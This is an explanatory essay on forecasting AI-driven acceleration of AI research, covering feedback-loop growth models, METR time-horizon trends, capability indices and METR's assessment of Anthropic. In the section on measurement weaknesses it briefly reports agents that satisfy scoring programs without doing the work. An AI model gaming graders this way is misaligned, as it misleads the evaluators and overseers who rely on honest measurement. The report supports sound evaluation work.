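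Estimates of c/b differ so much partly because researchers disagree about what to count as effort. When effort grows steadily for long enough, A grows c/b times as fast, so researchers can estimate the ratio from past growth. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles every nine months. If effort is measured by the number of researchers, and that number doubles every twelve months, c/b is 12/9, or 1.33, and full automation would cause an explosion. But companies have also been buying chips for experiments. If staff and chips together make effort double every six months, the same software growth gives a c/b of 6/9, or 0.67, and full automation would not cause an explosion.

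### Random timing and early detection

Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by some factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as A rises. An explosion is still certain if c is greater than b and impossible otherwise, but its date has a probability distribution, so even exact values of b and c would not be enough to predict it.

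The width of the distribution depends on the size of the improvements. This example uses Chan and colleagues' parameters and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. If each improvement raises A by 10%, Li and colleagues' formulas give an average wait of 17 months, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of a little over 2 months. If each improvement doubles A, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is 7 months. These numbers illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

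As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty also stays large relative to the time left to act. When each improvement doubles A, the standard deviation is always about 37% of the expected time remaining, whether that is a year or a week.

Small doubts about the parameters matter even more. Suppose a forecaster is certain that c exceeds b but thinks the difference could be arbitrarily small. A tiny difference means an extremely long wait, and Li and colleagues show that these cases make the average waiting time infinite, although the forecaster can still give a median.

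Starting dates are also uncertain because "doubling every four and a half months" can mean several things. If it describes the initial growth rate, the smooth version of the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If it means that the first doubling takes four and a half months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. A third way of fitting the equation gives 11.5 months.

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady growth. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows both the original rate and exactly how much the rate would rise after each improvement in an explosion. With improvements of 10% each and a 5% chance of error, the observer needs about 29 improvements, according to their approximate formula. By then A has grown about 16-fold, and on average two-thirds of the time before the explosion has passed. With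 improvements of 1% each, the observer needs about 129 of them but can tell sooner, when A has grown less than fourfold and only about two-fifths of the time has passed.

Real observers are in a worse position because they don't know the parameters, and the papers, experiments and new models they see don't correspond neatly to improvements. Ord adds that no finite stretch of growth can show whether a process would run to infinity, since that depends on what happens afterward.

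### The need for computing power

The main objection to the feedback law is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and one cluster of chips might have a very long queue for the cluster. A simple way to include this is to make research effort depend on two inputs:

E = L^s × K^(1−s)

L is AI labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If K is fixed and L rises in proportion to A, effort rises only as A^s. The condition for an explosion then changes from c > b to s × c > b. With Chan and colleagues' parameters, s must be above 0.72. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that s = 0.5, growth slows.

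Progress does not have to slow down if the company keeps buying chips. With s = 0.5 and the same parameters, A eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as the computing power for experiments. This progress would be rapid, but its pace would depend on the supply of chips.

This formula may be too generous, because it allows enough extra labour to make up for any shortage of experiments. An alternative is E = 2 / (1/L + 1/K), in which the scarcer input matters most. The table compares the two formulas when K stays at 1.

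| AI labour (L) | Effort if s = 0.5 | Effort if the scarcer input matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 2.00 |

In the second formula, an unlimited supply of AI researchers at most doubles research effort, and no value of c can produce an explosion without more computing power.

A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a little evidence about s. In separate questions, researchers said how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. If those losses would hurt equally, then 0.7^(1−s) = 0.6^s, which gives an s of about 0.41, well below 0.72. The calculation is crude because it combines hypothetical answers about human teams, but it suggests that OpenAI's researchers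 value computing power highly.

Those who expect an explosion can reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments whenever A doubles, then K rises with L and the original condition, c > b, applies again. This seems right for small experiments but is less convincing for full-scale tests, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make their largest models larger. AI researchers with better research taste could also learn more from each experiment, although there must be some limit to what anyone can learn without running one.

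Another reply is that computing power will not stay fixed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips, which would in turn pay for more. This loop could be powerful, but it needs factories and power stations, so each cycle takes much longer than a cycle of software improvement, and the loop better supports an explosion over years than one over months.

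The same issue comes up in arguments about recent progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics of METR's Anthropic study attribute the company's gains to spending on computing power that is growing even faster. If they are right, any estimate of c that credits those gains to AI labour will be too high.

### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has made the most widely discussed attempt to measure the loop as it exists now. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion from September 27, 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. If Naam's "strength" is the ratio c/b, his estimate implies a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with Chan and colleagues' 1.39.

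The evidence comes largely from OpenAI's reports on its own research. According to Naam's follow-up essay, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Those two figures alone can produce a shortfall of about the right size. Tokens per researcher doubled almost seven times, while experiments per researcher rose by about two-thirds of a doubling, so each doubling in tokens came with about a tenth of a doubling in experiments. If a self-sustaining loop needs a full doubling each time, this one is about ten times too weak. This arithmetic is only an illustration, and Naam describes the full calibration as tentative.

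The 124-fold increase is a poor measure of research effort, because it started from almost nothing. According to OpenAI (2026), the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the beginning of the year. Suppose agents then added 1% to what a researcher could do alone. After a 124-fold increase they would add 124%, so total effort would go from 1.01 to 2.24, a little over one doubling. The same rise in experiments would then imply a loop strength of about 0.6, and the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger. The 1% is invented, but Naam's conclusion is very sensitive to the starting point.

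The number of experiments is also a doubtful measure of output. OpenAI cautioned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. If researchers were already using all their chips, agents could have made experiments much better without making them much more numerous. On the other hand, if researchers now learn less from each experiment than they used to, the loop is weaker than the count suggests.

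The hardest assumption to test is that we can learn about a loop without people from one that includes them. In mid-2026, people still chose most of the work and rescued agents that got stuck, so much of the agents' extra output may have been waiting for a person. Agents are already becoming less dependent on people. OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Naam expects full automation eventually but argues that the diminishing returns would remain. They would, but the 2026 data cannot show how strong the loop would be once work no longer had to wait for people.

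A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength is 0.2, an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, totaling 1.25%. At a strength of 0.6, the total is 2.5%, so AI would progress two and a half times as fast as it would with the same outside investment and no feedback, without an intelligence explosion.

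## Extending benchmark trends into the future

The growth equations depend on parameters that researchers can barely estimate. Another way to forecast AI is to measure what models can do, plot the results over several years and extend the line. Most benchmarks work poorly for this because models soon get nearly everything right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a higher score would mean little.

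METR got around this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs for it. This scale has no upper limit, so a single trend line can in principle cover both GPT-2, which in 2019 managed tasks that take a person about two seconds, and models that do days of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) calls the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, its time horizon.

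### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.
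2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, with limits on time and on how many tokens it can use.
3. A program scores the attempts, and people review any success that looks illegitimate.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

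The curve has a simple formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, and a sixteenth if k is 0.5. A model with k = 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

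A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

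### The pace of the trend

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. This horizon is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 50% reliability. METR was fairly confident only that the true pace was between one and four doublings a year, or twofold to sixteenfold annual growth. Extrapolating from the 2024 and 2025 models alone made the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

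Later estimates mostly support the faster pace. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days over the long run and about 131 days for models since 2023. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

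The newest horizon estimates are also the least certain. METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks at the time could not reliably measure longer ones. Still, forecasters who relied on the trend have tended to guess too low. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, which already looked much too conservative by March (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

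### Extending the line to a month of work

To grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working month of 167 hours, the 50% horizon has to increase by a factor of about 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. The forecast date for reaching a working month depends on which trend the forecaster extends.

| Doubling time | Days needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 105 days | 355 | March 2027 |
| 131 days | 443 | June 2027 |
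| 196 days | 663 | January 2028 |
| Seven months (212 days) | 717 | March 2028 |

The fastest date is three months away, and the slowest is a year later. Requiring 80% success changes the dates by a similar amount, to October 2027 at the fastest pace and April 2029 at the slowest, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours and has two more doublings to go.

Forecast dates are not very sensitive to errors in the starting point. METR pointed out in 2025 that if all its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates would move by only about two years, assuming horizons double every seven months. With a doubling time of 105 days, they would move by less than one year. This holds only if the error is the same factor for every model. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope of the trend.

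Horizons may also grow faster than exponentially. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches one month in 314 days, compared with 355 if every doubling took 105 days. It reaches a 2,000-hour working year in 546 days instead of 731, and becomes infinite after 1,050 days.

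One reader of Todd's essay replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who has learned to finish tasks of several weeks cannot automatically lead a project of several years. METR's data through March 2025 fit a plain exponential much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but they include no models with horizons of weeks, where the bend should appear if the argument is right.

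A model with a month-long horizon would complete half of a set of self-contained software tasks that take people a month. That alone would not reach any of the milestones forecasters care about. An automated coder, for example, has to be good enough for a company to do without its engineers. Forecasters who use the trend therefore also have to estimate how long a model's horizon must be for it to be an automated coder, and they have no observed case to base the estimate on.

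### The capabilities index and the dispute over acceleration

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch uses models' benchmark scores to jointly estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no benchmarks in common can then be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Each doubling of METR's 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's estimate for models since 2023.

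Epoch thinks that progress sped up in early 2024, and METR's time horizons fit that view. There is more disagreement about whether it sped up again in 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch's scale put it roughly on the existing trend. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. Another reader replied that the outside estimates use Anthropic's own data, converted to Epoch's scale. Todd had also heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of an older model, which would make all its scores slightly too high.

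Todd considers four explanations for the jump. Anthropic may have been lucky or caught up with its rivals; it may have spent unusually heavily on training; AI may be learning general skills that make long tasks easier; or AI may already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd finds the first two most plausible. If heavy spending was the cause, the jump brought later progress forward, and growth should slow again.

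More recent models make luck a weaker explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models' results, but not those of Anthropic's unreleased models. When METR included the unreleased models, it found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's figure for the frontier. But that rate covers a period starting in August 2025, so it would average any late acceleration with slower months.

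There may be no right answer to how much progress has accelerated. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 120, a gain of 10 each year. Squaring the scores gives 10,000, 12,100 and 14,400. The ranking is the same, but progress now accelerates, from a gain of 2,100 to a gain of 2,300.

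Hours are a more natural unit, but equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people are not equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming equal difficulty, and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

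The dates don't support this as an explanation for the faster trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the horizon doubled every six months over most of the easy stretch. From o1 to Opus 4.6, over the harder stretch, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was less than five months.

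### Weaknesses in the measurements

METR has few long tasks, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem in the first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. METR's roughly 230 tasks also come from only about 80 families (METR, 2026), so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

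Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

The human times are uncertain too. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But it could also be wrong if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

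An agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which is why METR's staff review suspicious runs. Any cases they miss would inflate the time horizon most at high success rates. Take the model with k = 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and suppose that one in ten of its successes at every task length were illegitimate. Its true 50% horizon would be 12.8 hours, while its 80% horizon would fall by half, from four hours to two.

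Work can also pass every automatic check and still be unusable. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, human maintainers rejected half of the AI changes that passed the tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If maintainers rejected half of an agent's passing work on tasks of every length, the agent would have to pass the tests every time to reach a 50% success rate at any length.

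The tasks are unusually tidy, and METR acknowledges the differences from real work that Witkin lists: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake severely. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the graph covers only software and that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

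METR has since tried to include messier work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from newer tests, which included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small samples of judgment, but deciding what to test is a large part of research, so the results bear directly on when AI could replace researchers.

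### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared the benchmark trends with data on how agents perform for researchers at OpenAI and Google. The horizon at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

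Part of the gap probably arises because METR timed contractors who were seeing each task for the first time. On jobs from METR's everyday work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. If OpenAI's task lengths assume a researcher who already knows the code, this difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold. The adjustment should matter less for very long tasks, because someone who spends a month on a project has time to learn the code.

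If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 105 days, or three years if it doubles every seven months. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029 at the faster pace and early 2032 at the slower one. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is a more serious challenge to the forecasts. It is based on OpenAI's 80% horizon growing far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

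OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. While agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October, it rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A curve of METR's kind through each month's two points, placing each range at its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
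| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third. The 80% horizons are uncertain because they are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to fit the curve, but they are consistent with Naam's conclusion that reliable performance has improved slowly.

Which horizon matters depends on how easily people can check the work. If failures are obvious, a company can run the agent again, so a 50% success rate is very useful. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In that case, an agent that fails half the time may save little effort.

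OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. This could hide a good deal of progress, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The same agent would succeed 52% of the time overall if researchers split their requests equally between the two, but 38.5% if three-quarters of the requests were for the harder work. OpenAI could separate improvement in the models from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same set of old internal tasks.

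## Observations inside AI companies

OpenAI's success rates measure how well agents do the work researchers give them, but not whether the company's models improve faster as a result. Finding out requires comparing the pace of progress before and after the agents became useful, and most of the data is secret. METR had unusually close access to such data between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when its staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

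### What METR could see and publish

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project and accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, internal surveys, headcounts, counts of code written, and figures for spending on agents. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

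The full version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ran to about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version gives the overall conclusions freely and describes what is missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

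Outsiders can therefore debate the benchmark analysis but must take much of the rest on trust. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it as a whole, and some of them disagreed.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress also depends on computing power. Most of the staff on the project now believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

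The main published measurement is METR's estimate that growth in Anthropic's capabilities index has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

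The confidence interval does not cover every choice an analyst has to make. Across alternative analyses, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the result because it is a ratio. A normal pace a third higher than METR measured would lower the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.4.

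The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by another route, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He allowed for the one-off jump in ability that usually comes with a much larger training run, like the one behind the Mythos models, which makes the remaining trend less steep. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may well be true, but outsiders would have to give weight to evidence they cannot see. Even at a pace of 1.4, a year would bring about as much progress as 17 months did before, compared with 23 months at a pace of 1.9.

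Whether progress has fully doubled in speed also matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic accepts in its latest stock-market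 filing that it has now crossed the threshold.

### Why training compute does not explain it

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that a change in compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress. Suppose each tripling of training compute adds the same number of points to a model's score. A company that triples its compute every year then gains the same number of points every year. To double that pace through compute alone, it would have to start multiplying its compute by nine every year.

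In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders have typically overestimated these figures.

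Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace themselves with limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Kaplan doubts that loss would work alone, because capabilities can rise without loss falling. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

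These comparisons show that much of the progress happens after pretraining, but they do not separate the effect of better methods from the effect of using more compute for reinforcement learning.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR does not think they can explain why it lasted.

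The public evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work, and one described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in over 90% of it. Earlier in the year it led almost none. People still supervise this work, and METR heard that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting researchers rather than AI working on its own.

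A company's researchers have to become much more than twice as productive for its models to improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that their labour needs to speed up roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the speed-up is uncertain.
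2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary figure may be about ten.

Kaplan's account would make the requirement a little less extreme. The range of 2.5 to 3 in the first step fits a company that gets between half and two-thirds of its progress from algorithms. If the share were 80%, algorithms would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast. Instead of speeding up six to ninefold at first, labour would have to speed up about fivefold, which is still a very large effect for a tool that mostly assists people.

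METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted this analysis too, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of the bottlenecks looked.

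### What staff report about their own productivity

Cotra noted that a tenfold speed-up is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait for a colleague's review or for an experiment to finish. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

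The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speed-up in labour strictly. The speed-up is fourfold if the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one. Finishing one coding task in a twelfth of the usual time does not show a twelvefold speed-up in this sense.

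Output is easier to count, but it can be a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

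The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant, because people in late 2026 may be no better at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI.

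Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original group (from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the newcomers (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). It warned that these estimates were unreliable and probably understated the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

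This kind of selection can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 80% on the other half, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The true saving is 45%. If the programmer submits only the first half, the trial finds 10%, no matter how carefully METR randomises those tasks. Time was also hard to measure because some participants worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier, but could not say how much.

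### Tadepalli's objections

The economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on METR's assessment but was at first largely convinced by it. By November 22, Tadepalli had become much less comfortable with how forecasters were using the assessment (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

One objection is that faster AI research is weak evidence about whether AI will master other fields. The AI Futures Project, which moved its forecast dates earlier after METR's report, treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as just more AI research. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think something outside AI research will delay it, such as the need to collect data in other fields. METR's assessment covered neither that data nor those fields, so it gives people who already expected this delay no reason to change their minds.

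One reply is that automated researchers could work on the bottleneck, for example by finding methods that learn from less data. They could not make a crop grow or a patient recover any faster, so this reply is stronger for some fields than others. Another reply is that benchmarks may understate the change. Rodriguez notes that AI's progress on mathematics tests has not sped up much, though AI is now helping to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. But answers in mathematics are easy to check, so this is weak evidence about management or law. Tadepalli considers a bottleneck in vaguer tasks plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

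The other main objection concerns computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic must have increased the latter, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

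software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

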